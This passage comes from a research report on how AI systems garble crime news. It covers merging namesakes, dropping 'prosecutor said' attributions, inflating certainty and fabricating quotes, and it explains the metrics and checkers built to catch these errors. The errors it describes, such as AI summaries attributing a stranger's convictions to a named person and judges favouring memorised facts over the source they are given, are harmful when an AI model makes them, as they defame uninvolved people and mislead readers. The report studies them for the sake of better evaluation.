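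If the system adds his concert, the false answer about Adam makes four claims: he is a cellist, he has three albums, he plays on Friday, and prosecutors charged him with fraud. Each claim has a supporting page about someone named Adam, so the FActScore is 4/4, or 100%.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives real examples of this error in AI-written biographies. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of a man in American football. Another biography began with the historian John Hemming, then gave him a second man's school and a third man's physics degree in one sentence. Both biographies had a FActScore of 100%.

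Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, adds two steps. It first groups the facts that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about one person. For each group it then finds the real person who fits best, and checks the group against that person's page only:

D-FActScore = (1 / |A|) · Σᵢ Σ 1[Cᵢ supports a],

where the inner sum covers the facts in group i and Cᵢ is the page chosen for that group. All four facts about Adam form one group, because the answer reads as the story of one man. The cellist fits best. His page supports three facts and not the charge, so the score is 3/4, or 75%. An answer that described a cellist and, separately, another Adam who faces a fraud charge would form two groups and score 100%.

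Chiang and Lee tested this effect on 500 names that Wikipedia lists for an average of 4.6 people each. They retrieved five passages for each name and asked models for a biography. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. Average scores fell from 94.8 on FActScore to 78.4 on D-FActScore for Llama 2 13B, from 91.9 to 83.2 for Tulu, and from 98.3 to 92.1 for an early version of ChatGPT. Readers thought each Llama biography described one person, but the biographies combined facts about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually kept people with the same name separate.

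Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied more sentences from the passages, but lower on D-FActScore because it was worse at telling people apart. A model can therefore copy accurately and still confuse two people. According to Chiang and Lee, citation recall, the share of an answer's statements that their cited passages fully support, also fails to detect this error. The false answer about Adam could cite the concert listing for the albums and Rita's article for the charge, and each passage would support the statement it was cited for.

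D-FActScore is an improvement, but it has two limits for crime news. First, it gives every fact the same weight, so a biography of the cellist with 19 true facts and the false fraud charge would score 95%. Second, if most of the answer came from Rita's article, the accused man would be the best match. D-FActScore would then count the charge as correct and "cellist" as the error, although a reader interested in the concert would still believe that the cellist was facing trial.

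The automatic version, which uses language models in place of annotators, also misses some of the merging. For Llama, the gap between the two scores was 16 points with human annotators but only nine with the automatic version, so a developer who relied on the automatic version would have seen about half of it.

The tested models all date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so these percentages are not estimates for current systems. The error still occurred in December 2025, when Google's Overview about MacIsaac appeared, but one case cannot show how often it happens. All three teams published their test data, so other researchers could repeat the experiments with current models.

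In the biography experiment, Wikipedia titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" identified the man each passage was about, but newspapers provide no such labels. On the other hand, the researchers chose names they knew to be ambiguous, while many real searches involve only one person.

### Names that are harder to separate

When a famous person and a private person share a name, an AI system can attribute either one's crimes to the other. In MacIsaac's case, a celebrity was given the convictions of a little-known man, while in Battle's case the convicted man had his own Wikipedia page. The experiments disagree about how much fame matters. Pham and colleagues give an example of a model that describes President Washington and leaves out his namesakes. But Chiang and Lee examined biographies in which the model wrote about only one of the several people covered in the passages, and it chose the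 person with the most-viewed Wikipedia page in 45% to 55% of cases. Choosing at random among two or three people would give a third to a half, so fame had at most a modest effect.

The consequences are probably worse for the private person. Many readers know enough about a celebrity to doubt a surprising conviction, although the leaders of the First Nation believed the one about MacIsaac. An employer who looks up a job applicant may know only the name and the town. If the system attributes a famous namesake's fraud conviction to the applicant, the employer may find nothing else online to contradict it.

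Spelling is an unreliable clue to identity when a name comes from another writing system. The Chinese names 李伟 and 李薇 are both usually written "Li Wei" in Latin letters, so an English article about one person can look like an article about the other. Conversely, newspapers may spell the same man's Arabic name Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed. A system that treated every difference in spelling as a difference in person would have protected Jeffery Battle. But if newspapers reported that Mohammed was charged in May and that Muhammad, the same man, was acquitted in October, the system could miss the connection and keep presenting him as a defendant. Lee and colleagues include some transliterated names, such as Nengren, the name of two Chinese temples, but don't report separate results for them.

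Relatives may share a surname, a town and sometimes a first name, so the details that separate strangers don't help. Relatives also tend to appear in the same report. If Adam's brother gives evidence at the fraud trial, an article that uses only surnames will call both men by the same name, and a passage from the middle may not show which brother is on trial. A father and son with the same full name may be distinguishable only by age, and the age in an old article is out of date. None of the three experiments tested relatives separately.

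The wrongly accused person may also have a record for a different offense. In 2001 a Canadian judge gave MacIsaac an absolute discharge for possessing marijuana, which means a finding of guilt without a conviction. Global News describes it as his only real run-in with the law. If a summary mentioned "past legal trouble" before listing the other man's offenses, a reader who checked only the first part would find it confirmed. Someone with a real conviction can't truthfully respond that he has no criminal record. He has to explain which offense is his and which isn't, and so repeats the true one to everyone who reads the correction. This gives people with a record a reason not to complain publicly, so they may be underrepresented in reported cases.

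## When an allegation is restated as a fact

An answer can name the right Adam, correctly call him the defendant and still go further than the article does. If it reads "Adam emptied a widow's account", it has dropped Paula, the prosecutor who made that claim in court. Such lost attribution is easy to confuse with several other faults:

| Fault | Sentence in the answer | What Rita's article reports |
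|---|---|---|
| Lost attribution | "Adam emptied a widow's account." | Paula alleges it |
| Wrong speaker | "Wendy told the court that Adam emptied the account." | Paula said it; Wendy reported the transfers |
| Charge turned into a conviction | "A court convicted Adam of defrauding a widow." | Adam faces a charge |
| Omitted denial | "Paula told the court that Adam emptied a widow's account." | Paula said it, and Adam denies it |
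| Outdated status | "Adam is awaiting trial", after a jury has acquitted him or prosecutors have dropped the case | Adam faced a charge on Monday |

If a summary credits the prosecutor's words to Wendy, the bank clerk, they are still an allegation, but readers will weigh them differently. They expect a prosecutor to argue for guilt, while a bank clerk sounds like a neutral witness. Broadcasters' audits have also found news assistants altering quotations, which can happen even when the assistant names the right speaker.

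An omitted denial is harder to catch because the sentence reporting the allegation is true and names its source. Someone who compared that sentence with the article would find no error in it. The Reuters handbook (2008) treats giving accused people a chance to respond as a duty of fairness. A system can also easily drop a sentence like "Adam denies it", because "it" means nothing without the sentence before.

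The word "allegedly" only partly solves the problem. "Adam allegedly emptied a widow's account" keeps the doubt but leaves out who is making the accusation. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the *New York Times* stylebook prefers "accused of", "charged with" or "suspected of". In that style, a writer who has to use "alleged" applies it to the offense ("an alleged theft") and never to the person ("an alleged thief").

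A model can lose an attribution even when it copies an article word for word. AP's *When is it ok to use anonymous sources*, a guide from the Associated Press news agency, tells reporters to name the source in the sentence where a claim first appears, and again later unless the context makes the source perfectly clear. Suppose Rita's article continued after Paula's quotation with "The money went on a boat." A newspaper reader would understand that this is still the prosecutor's account. If the system splits the article between the two sentences, the model receives the claim about the boat without the quotation that shows whose claim it is.

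### Three AI tools and 300 documents about TikTok

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested AI tools on 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, the sort of collection an investigative reporter might build. Their five questions ranged from a very broad request for the dominant arguments for a ban to a very specific request for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, point by point, with testimony and page numbers. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents available.

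The researchers ran the tests in July and August 2025, and newer versions have since replaced the ones they tested. ChatGPT (running GPT-5) and NotebookLM (Google's tool for asking questions about one's own documents) retrieved passages from the collection, while Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the documents in its prompt, about 923,000 tokens for the full set. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave ten answers while the others gave 15.

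One of the researchers then read the 40 answers sentence by sentence, looking for statements that the documents didn't support:

| Tool | Answers | Answers with an unsupported statement | Average number of such statements in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but only the counts given here fit the number of answers each tool gave. In total, 12 of the 40 answers (30%) were flawed, and they contained about 36 unsupported statements. The researcher rated half of these statements as moderate errors and five as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented a TikTok ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited did not mention.

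Most of the errors were overinterpretations. Very few were invented facts, although several answers contained fabricated quotations. The models described documents in ways the text didn't justify, such as saying they were written for a general audience, and turned attributed claims into universal statements. They presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an uncontested fact about TikTok's dangers, and restated the worries of someone quoted in a news article as their own assertions. Hedges didn't always help, because a phrase like "is seen as" doesn't identify who sees it that way. All three tools made both kinds of error.

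The percentages therefore cover every kind of unsupported statement, and Hagar and colleagues don't report how many of these were lost attributions. They describe their results as directional, which is fair for 40 answers on one topic. Even if Gemini and NotebookLM were equally reliable, a gap at least as wide as six flawed answers to two would arise by chance about one time in five.

They suggest that NotebookLM did better because it has to cite its sources. That is plausible, but the tools also differ in their models and in how they handle documents, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Citing an article also doesn't attribute the allegation to the person who made it. A link from "Adam emptied a widow's account" to Rita's article shows where the sentence came from, but a reader who doesn't click it won't learn that Paula said it.

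Hagar and colleagues sorted the errors using a 2023 scheme with categories such as wrong numbers and dates. Almost all the errors fell under "miscellaneous". They suggest that newsroom evaluations may need finer categories, including one for "attribution loss" and one for unsupported descriptions of a source or its audience. The case for the first is strong in crime news, because a developer who counts only invented names, numbers and dates would find no error in "Adam emptied a widow's account".

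The checklist for judging summaries in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) covers something close to this category. It includes a question about whether a summary keeps claims tied to the particular people or studies that made them, and places it under certainty, beside questions about dropped words such as "may" and "suggests".

### Attribution and certainty

Certainty has better measurements than attribution, and the two overlap. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, count "according to" among the phrases that tell readers how firmly to believe a claim. They asked five models to paraphrase 397 scientific findings, and to rewrite them as *The New York Times* might report them. The models also paraphrased or simplified 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model judged which version of each text sounded more certain. If c is the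 certainty of a text, the change is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original),

and certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. Going from "Paula told the court that Adam emptied the account" to "Adam emptied the account" gives a positive δ.

When AI models rewrote findings as news, they changed the certainty in 44% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Across all the tasks, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Journalists' own reports of the same findings changed certainty in 24% of cases, although this was not a controlled comparison. Larger models still had the problem, with Claude Opus 4.7 distorting findings in 56% of its news rewrites. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and to avoid unsupported content lowered the average rate for news from 64% to 42%.

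These figures probably overstate the danger for crime reports. Distortion was much lower for the radiology sentences, at 13% to 38%. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model's training data may include general scientific claims but nothing about a particular patient, so the model has less familiar, firmer wording to draw on. A little-known defendant is like the patient in this respect. The measure is also imprecise, because human judges agreed only weakly about which of two texts was more certain.

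Two of the models with high distortion rates often added openings such as "Scientists have", followed by verbs such as "discovered". This wording names a source but also makes the claim sound more certain. The equivalent in Adam's case would be "Prosecutors have established that Adam emptied the account". A check for a named source alone would accept this sentence, even though it presents the dispute as settled.

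### Testing whether a model knows who said something

Several benchmarks test quote attribution, the task of matching words to speakers. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on short quotations by public figures. One of their two sets has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black and White men and women. The other has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. Models recognize famous authors more often, so the researchers matched the groups by how many Google results each name produced.

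The researchers gave the models each quotation with two prompts. In the direct prompt, they asked for the author's name, and in the indirect prompt, they asked for a brief summary of the context in which the author wrote the words, without asking for a name. In some runs, they also gave the model five quotations with their authors, including the quotation being tested.

Without that help, GPT-5.1, one of the two strongest models, named the right author for 27% of the first set and 23% of the second when asked directly, and for 13% and 11% when asked indirectly. At least six of the 11 models scored below 10% on both sets even when asked directly. In the first set, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group.

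With the author's name in the prompt, direct questions produced nearly perfect scores. Indirect questions did not. Berman and colleagues call this failure evidence-conditioned suppression and define it as

S = Pr(the answer lacks the correct author | the prompt contains the correct author),

measured with the indirect prompt. Depending on the group of authors, S was 0.4% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% to 12% for GPT-5.1 and 15% to 32% for Llama 4 Maverick. The models had to answer in a single sentence, which encourages them to leave things out, but short news summaries work under similar pressure. When the researchers added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the prompt, all the models came close to perfect again. The models could find the name, but they often didn't treat it as worth including.

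Identifying the author of a famous quotation resembles finding the speaker in a news article, since a model can give the wrong name or no name in either task. But without retrieved text, identifying the author mainly tests memory. Paula's name is in the article, so a score of 27% is weak evidence of how well models read court reports. The runs with names supplied are a closer comparison, although they were easier than an article, where the speaker may be "she" and her name three paragraphs earlier. Omitting the name also means something different in the two tasks. Berman and colleagues don't claim that naming the author is always the correct response to their indirect prompt, whereas a summary that repeats Paula's accusation without naming a source changes what the reader is told.

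Earlier tests did use news articles. For *DirectQuote*, Zhang and Liu (2021) collected 10,279 quotations from 13 news outlets and had annotators mark the speaker in the surrounding text. Their best system, built on the language model BERT, reached an F1 score of 87 out of 100 for finding quotations and speakers together. But the annotation rules would have hidden much of what matters in a crime story. They covered only words inside quotation marks, so "Adam denies it" would not count. Annotators could mark a pronoun as the speaker, and they left out titles, so the correct answer for the invented article would be "Paula", not "prosecutor Paula".

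Later datasets fill some of these gaps. *NewsQuote* (2023) includes indirect speech. *SumREN* (2022) covers summaries of what people said, and its system extracted their statements first, an early form of quoting before summarizing. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could find all 557 sourced statements in 34 articles. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the most, 77%, and named the right source for about 80% of those, so it found and correctly attributed roughly six in ten statements. No model scored much above 35% at identifying why the source was in the story, such as being a party to a lawsuit. Much stronger models have replaced all six, but that last skill deserves a new test, because a reader needs to know that Paula is the prosecutor to judge her claim.

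None of these benchmarks measures lost attribution directly. A suitable test would give models articles containing attributed accusations, ask for ordinary summaries, and count how often the summaries keep the attribution.

### Charges, verdicts and cases that disappear

A small change of wording can make an allegation read as a fact. In guidance published by Texas Public Radio (2018), editors at the US broadcaster NPR warn against writing that someone is charged "for" a crime instead of "with" it, because "for" ties the suspect too closely to the act. They also compare two headlines about a former sports official, one saying "arrested for tampering" with evidence and the other "arrested, accused of tampering". A model that shortens the second headline to the first removes the word that shows the tampering is only alleged.

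Models may also lean toward guilt because they read the prosecution's account. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) attributes a bias toward "guilty" in models that predict verdicts to prosecutors' narratives. Adding an AI agent that argues for the defense reduced the rate of false guilty predictions. Predicting a verdict is a different task from summarizing an article, but a news report written on the day of a charge often relies on the prosecution too. Rita's article spends two sentences on the case against Adam and three words on his side.

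A journalism textbook from NC State, a US university, recommends describing an acquitted defendant as "acquitted" or "not guilty" rather than "innocent". If a jury acquits Adam, an answer that calls him innocent goes further than the verdict, though this mistake is much less likely to hurt him than stating an allegation against him as fact.

A search will usually find something about an acquittal but may find nothing about a dropped case. AP has stopped naming suspects in minor crime stories, explaining that these are brief items about an arrest and that it is unlikely to cover the case further. Newspapers that still print such names may never report that prosecutors dropped the charge. A search for Adam would then find only Monday's article.

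Dates protect against this error better than careful verbs do. "Adam faces a fraud charge" becomes false when the case ends, but "Prosecutors charged Adam with fraud on March 3" stays true and shows the reader how old the information is.

### May a summary drop "police said"?

Journalists disagree about how much attribution a story needs. Poynter's *Attribution and Sourcing* (2003) lists positions ranging from naming a source for everything the reporter doesn't know first-hand to warning that too much attribution clutters reports. The Online News Association's *Sources* describes a similar split over whether a story can open with a firmly established fact and name the source later. AP requires attribution for "any disputable facts" that its own staff did not witness, gather or confirm.

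A summary can reasonably omit some attribution. If an article says that, according to police, a burst pipe closed the courthouse at noon, leaving out "according to police" misleads nobody. An AI system witnesses nothing, so if it followed AP's rule literally, it would have to name a source in almost every sentence, and readers would soon stop noticing the sources. Reuters also warns that "claimed" and "according to" can suggest doubt. For example, "The widow says her money is gone" sounds skeptical if her bank statement shows an empty account.

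It is hard to tell what is undisputed from the handful of passages a system is given. They may contain no denial only because nobody has yet asked the other side. The first Minneapolis police statement about George Floyd's death said that he seemed to be in medical distress. As the Gateway Journalism Review recounts, it left out that the officer Derek Chauvin had knelt on his neck for more than nine minutes. A summary written that first day from the police statement alone would have contained no sign of a dispute. Including "police said" would at least have shown readers that the account came from the people whose conduct was in question.

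The rule should be stricter for accusations, which should keep their attribution even if no denial appears anywhere. A criminal charge is by definition a claim awaiting a decision, so it is open to dispute even before the accused responds. The BBC's *Section 03 Accuracy* likewise says that allegations the broadcaster can't corroborate should normally be attributed. The attribution adds only a few words, and without it a named person who had no part in writing the summary can lose a job. The two versions also make different claims. If the jury acquits Adam, "Paula told the court that Adam emptied the account" is still true, but "Adam emptied the account" is a claim the court declined to accept.

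Attributing an accusation doesn't make it harmless, since some readers will believe the prosecutor anyway. After a conviction or a guilty plea, a summary can reasonably state without attribution that Adam defrauded the widow, although "a jury found" is safer while an appeal is possible. Before the verdict, a single sentence can contain both fact and allegation. If Adam agrees that he transferred the money but says the widow gave it to him, a summary can report the transfers as fact, but it still needs to attribute the word "defrauded" to Paula.

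## Whether the cited page supports the claim

To decide whether "Adam emptied a widow's account" goes further than Rita's article, a reader can open the article and compare the two. Researchers who test AI answers make this comparison thousands of times, so they need a rule that different readers will apply in the same way. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". Let s be a statement in the answer, and P the pages or passages that the system cites for it. The statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that

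"According to P, s."

The sentence "According to Rita's article, prosecutors charged Adam with defrauding a widow" passes. "According to Rita's article, Rita was charged with defrauding a widow" is false and fails, because Rita appears in the article only as its writer. Lost attribution is harder to judge. A strict reader will reject "According to Rita's article, Adam emptied a widow's account", because Rita attributes that claim to Paula. A hasty reader may accept it, because "according to" seems to supply the attribution that the answer dropped. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to reject statements that were misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even slight details. By that rule, a summary that leaves out Adam's denial could also fail.

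A cited page can support a claim without stating it directly. For example, suppose a page lists George Harrison's birthday, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, in November 1968. The page supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't mention his age.

Whether a page supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. If Rita mistyped Adam's age and he is really 42, "Adam is 41" has support but is false. "Adam has hired a lawyer" may be true, but it has no support because the article doesn't mention a lawyer. Testing for support is easier than testing for truth, since nobody has to find out what happened to the widow's money. It also helps show where an error began. If a false accusation appears in the cited article, the newspaper made the mistake. If it doesn't, the AI system probably did. The standard leaves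 the quality of the source to other measures, and it doesn't cover whether a citation is faithful, meaning that the system really used the page to produce the claim.

### Making the claim self-contained

A reader can't check "He was charged on Monday with defrauding a widow" without knowing who "he" is and which Monday it was. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply their test to a reworded version of the statement that keeps its meaning but makes sense on its own. They also tie each statement to a time, because one like "Adam is awaiting trial" can go out of date.

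Rewriting a claim can expose an identity error, such as the false answer that merges Adam the cellist with the accused man. When two people share a name, the rewritten claim has to include the details that tell them apart. Replacing "he" with "Adam" in the sentence about the charge doesn't help, because both men have that name. The error shows only in the full version, "Adam, the cellist, was charged on Monday with defrauding a widow", because nothing in Rita's article connects the accused man with a cello.

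Names in the source need the same care. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes a claim that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*, backed by a passage that mentions only "Pickler". The human label was "not attributable", but the language model GPT-3.5 accepted the claim. A checker that rejected surname-only matches might have stopped Google's false statement that the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had criminal convictions.

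Rashkin and colleagues had annotators read each answer before seeing the source, because people who have seen the source tend to fill in whatever the answer leaves unclear. In one test of 200 conversations, annotators could interpret only 43% of the answers from a small model called T5. They found that the source supported 83% of those, so about 36% of all the answers were both interpretable and supported.

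A program that rewrites claims could make the same mistake as a generous reader. If it replaced "he" with "Adam, the defendant", the false statement about the cellist would become a true one about the defendant, and the checker would approve it.

### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned the idea of support into two scores that a program can calculate. Their benchmark, ALCE, splits each answer into sentences and compares every sentence with the 100-word passages it cites. The comparison uses an entailment checker, a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Let Cᵢ be the passages cited for sentence sᵢ, and let φ(p, s) be 1 if the checker finds that text p supports sentence s, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

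recall(sᵢ) = φ(Cᵢ, sᵢ),

where the checker reads all the cited passages together. A sentence without a citation scores 0. The answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences.

For citation precision, the program removes one citation at a time. A citation c is irrelevant if

φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1.

A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's citation precision is the average score of its citations.

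Suppose a system has cut the invented article in two. The "charge passage" runs from the byline to "defrauding a widow", and the "court passage" contains the rest. The system has also found the cellist's concert listing, and it gives this answer:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adam was charged with defrauding a widow." | Charge passage, concert listing | 1 | 1, 0 |
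| "Prosecutor Paula said that Adam emptied the widow's account." | Charge passage, court passage | 1 | 1, 1 |
| "Rita was charged with defrauding a widow." (false) | Charge passage | 0 | 0 |

The charge passage supports the first sentence alone, so the concert listing is irrelevant. The second sentence needs both its passages. The court passage quotes Paula but calls the victim only "her", while the charge passage mentions the widow but not what Paula said. Removing either one breaks the support, so both citations count. Nothing supports the third sentence. The scores are

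citation recall = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 ≈ 67%,

citation precision = (1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 60%.

The useless link to a concert lowers precision as much as the link attached to the false charge against Rita. Recall distinguishes between the two, but it would fall just as far if the third sentence had given the wrong day for the hearing.

ALCE passes each sentence to the checker without resolving pronouns, which is one reason citation recall can miss an identity error. A system can also get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the top passage and citing it, so Gao and colleagues measure correctness and fluency separately.

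Gao and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human judgments. The checker's decisions matched people's 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision. Some of the disagreement on precision arises because annotators gave credit to citations that partly supported a sentence, and the checker can't detect partial support. For one set of questions, they also generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. This raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but the human score by only 4.6. A developer who uses a checker to select answers should therefore measure the improvement with a different method.

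In 2023, about half the answers that the best models in the study gave to open-ended questions lacked full support. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a citation recall of 61% and a precision of 58% on ALCE for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these figures mainly show how earlier models performed.

### Why matching words misses a role error

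Comparing a claim with its source by counting shared words takes less computation. All seven words of the false sentence "Rita was charged with defrauding a widow" appear in the invented article, as do all seven words of "Adam was charged with defrauding a widow". Both sentences score 7/7, although the article supports only the one about Adam.

ROUGE-2, a common measure that counts shared pairs of neighboring words, also produces a tie. Four of the six pairs in each sentence occur in the article: "was charged", "with defrauding", "defrauding a" and "a widow". The accurate paraphrase "Prosecutors have accused Adam of fraud" shares one of its six words with the article and no pairs. Either method would rank the false accusation against Rita above this correct statement about Adam.

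*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) explains that word-overlap measures give every part of a text the same weight, so a large overlap can outweigh a small change that reverses the meaning. More elaborate measures can fail in the same way. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) tested measures on several summaries of a made-up debate about office spending. ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings, both penalized a paraphrase more than a summary that credited a statement to the wrong speaker.

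Language models have also had trouble with swapped roles. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) found that models were less sensitive to a reversal of who did what to whom than to a change of participant. The smallest version of GPT-2 showed no sensitivity to the reversal. The paper tested word prediction, not fact-checking, but its results suggest why a checker needs training on the relation between two texts.

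### Entailment checkers and language-model judges

An entailment checker takes the source as a "premise" and the claim as a "hypothesis", and returns a probability that the claim follows from the source. Some checkers also report whether the source contradicts the claim. Developers train these checkers on pairs of texts that people have labeled. Unlike a method that only counts words, a checker can use word order to tell who defrauded whom.

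A checker's accuracy depends partly on how much of the source it reads. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) found that comparing single sentences was not enough, because a pronoun may refer to someone named earlier and a summary may combine several sentences. It also found that summarizers' mistakes most often involved names, numbers and pronouns. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports that an entailment model gave low scores to summary sentences that drew on several parts of a document, although the summary was not necessarily wrong. In a small test with three analysts, a model that compared embeddings was better at finding supporting sentences.

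An entailment checker will also pass a sentence that accurately reports Paula's accusation but omits Adam's denial, although an annotator following Rashkin and colleagues' instructions could reject it.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the claim, the source and written instructions, and returns a label or a score. It can also give reasons, which make its mistakes easier to trace. But it may rely on what it learned in training instead of the source it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) asked such judges to grade answers against a reference, then replaced the correct name in the reference with another. The judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference. In a well-known criminal case, if the model learned about a conviction in training and the cited article reports that a court has overturned it, the model might reject the up-to-date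 answer.

A model that grades its own work poses a similar risk. If it misreads a byline while writing an answer, it could easily misread it again while checking. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) found GPT-4 about 85% accurate at judging answers from Microsoft's Bing, but GPT-4 had also written those answers, which the researchers warned could bias the result.

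Many news sites charge for access, which makes it harder to check whether an article supports a claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test with 6,350 academic citations that didn't support the claims attached to them. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the cited paper was accessible, but dropped to between 66% and 80% when it was behind a paywall. A checker that sees only the headline and first paragraph of a court report may similarly have to guess.

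### How AttributionBench tests the checkers

Researchers need claims that people have already labeled to measure how well a checker works. Li and colleagues combined seven datasets of questions, answers and evidence into one benchmark that labels each example "attributable" or "not attributable". Half the examples in each test set are attributable. Four of the datasets also provide 13,322 training examples, while the other three test whether a checker works on unfamiliar data. The main score, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

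GPT-4, instructed to reason step by step but given no special training, averaged 73 out of 100 on the first four datasets and 79 on the other three. The best of the specially trained checkers reached 79 and 84. GPT-4 scored 82 on AttributedQA, where claims are short, but 59 on ExpertQA, which contains specialists' questions. It wrongly accepted claims in 26% of all ExpertQA examples, and since half the examples lack support, this means it accepted about half of the unsupported claims.

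Li and colleagues then read 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. In 66% of them, the model had missed or misread a detail, such as a name, date, event or logical connection. One piece of evidence described someone who seemed to have been a Party leader and fell out of favor with the regime. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that this person "became a traitor". A model summarizing crime news could make the same kind of error by calling a suspect who left town a fugitive.

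Another 27% of the mistakes came from people and models seeing different text. Annotators had often viewed the whole web page, while the model received only an extract. Some human labels were therefore doubtful, and a checker could be marked wrong for a reasonable decision.

Changing the instructions made little difference. The main effect of stricter prompts was fewer wrongly accepted claims and more wrongly rejected ones. Giving GPT-3.5 the full answer along with the claim didn't raise its average score either, so context seems to help only if it is first written into the claim.

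All these models are from 2024 or earlier, but the benchmark is still in use. A recent study shows that the performance of newer checkers also varies between its datasets.

### Whether one checker works on every dataset

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tests eight automatic scorers on 1,610 claims from four of AttributionBench's datasets. Some scorers compare words or embeddings, while others are trained entailment models. One of the eight is MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents. The study also covers HAGRID, a separate set of 2,150 labeled claims, and tests Claude Opus 4.8 as a language-model judge on a smaller sample.

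The researchers measured performance with AUROC. Apart from ties, it is

AUROC = Pr(a supported claim scores higher than an unsupported one),

for one claim of each kind picked at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for four of the scorers and the judge:

| Dataset | Shared words | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
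| AttributedQA | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| HAGRID | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | Not tested |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but no better than guessing on LFQA, where BERTScore scored highest. Another entailment model reached 0.72 on LFQA, so not all entailment models fail on that dataset. Long evidence may have contributed to the poor result, since the cited text averaged 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA. But doubling the amount of text the model could read didn't help, and Ding and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause. A 600-word court report is longer than the average evidence in any of the four AttributionBench datasets.

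Simple word matching scored 0.80 or more on two datasets, which seems to contradict the example of Rita. The scores are probably high because many unsupported claims in those datasets cite passages about a different subject, which word counts can detect. A role error names the wrong person but keeps the same subject, so a checker can score well on a benchmark and still miss every false accusation against a reporter.

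Choosing a checker by its average result also failed. Ding and colleagues picked the checker with the best average on three datasets and used it on the fourth. On average, its AUROC was 0.172 lower than that of the best checker for that dataset. When they always used MiniCheck, the gap was only 0.044. They recommend labeling a sample of the material the checker will be used on. A news company could do this with answers about court reports.

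Checkers' performance also varied between two sets of news summaries. On summaries of CNN articles, BERTScore was the best of the reported checkers, at 0.77 against 0.67 for MiniCheck. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, MiniCheck was best at 0.78, while BERTScore fell to 0.54. Even within news, a checker's results on one outlet's articles may not predict its results on another's.

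Claude avoided the collapses but was not always the best choice, and it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers. It also failed to return a valid score for 72 of 480 claims. In a separate test on 160 claims, Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other far more than with the human labels. That agreement doesn't prove they are right, because two models may make the same mistakes. Some of the human labels could also be wrong, given what Li and colleagues found about the extracts.

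### Tests with a planted wrong name

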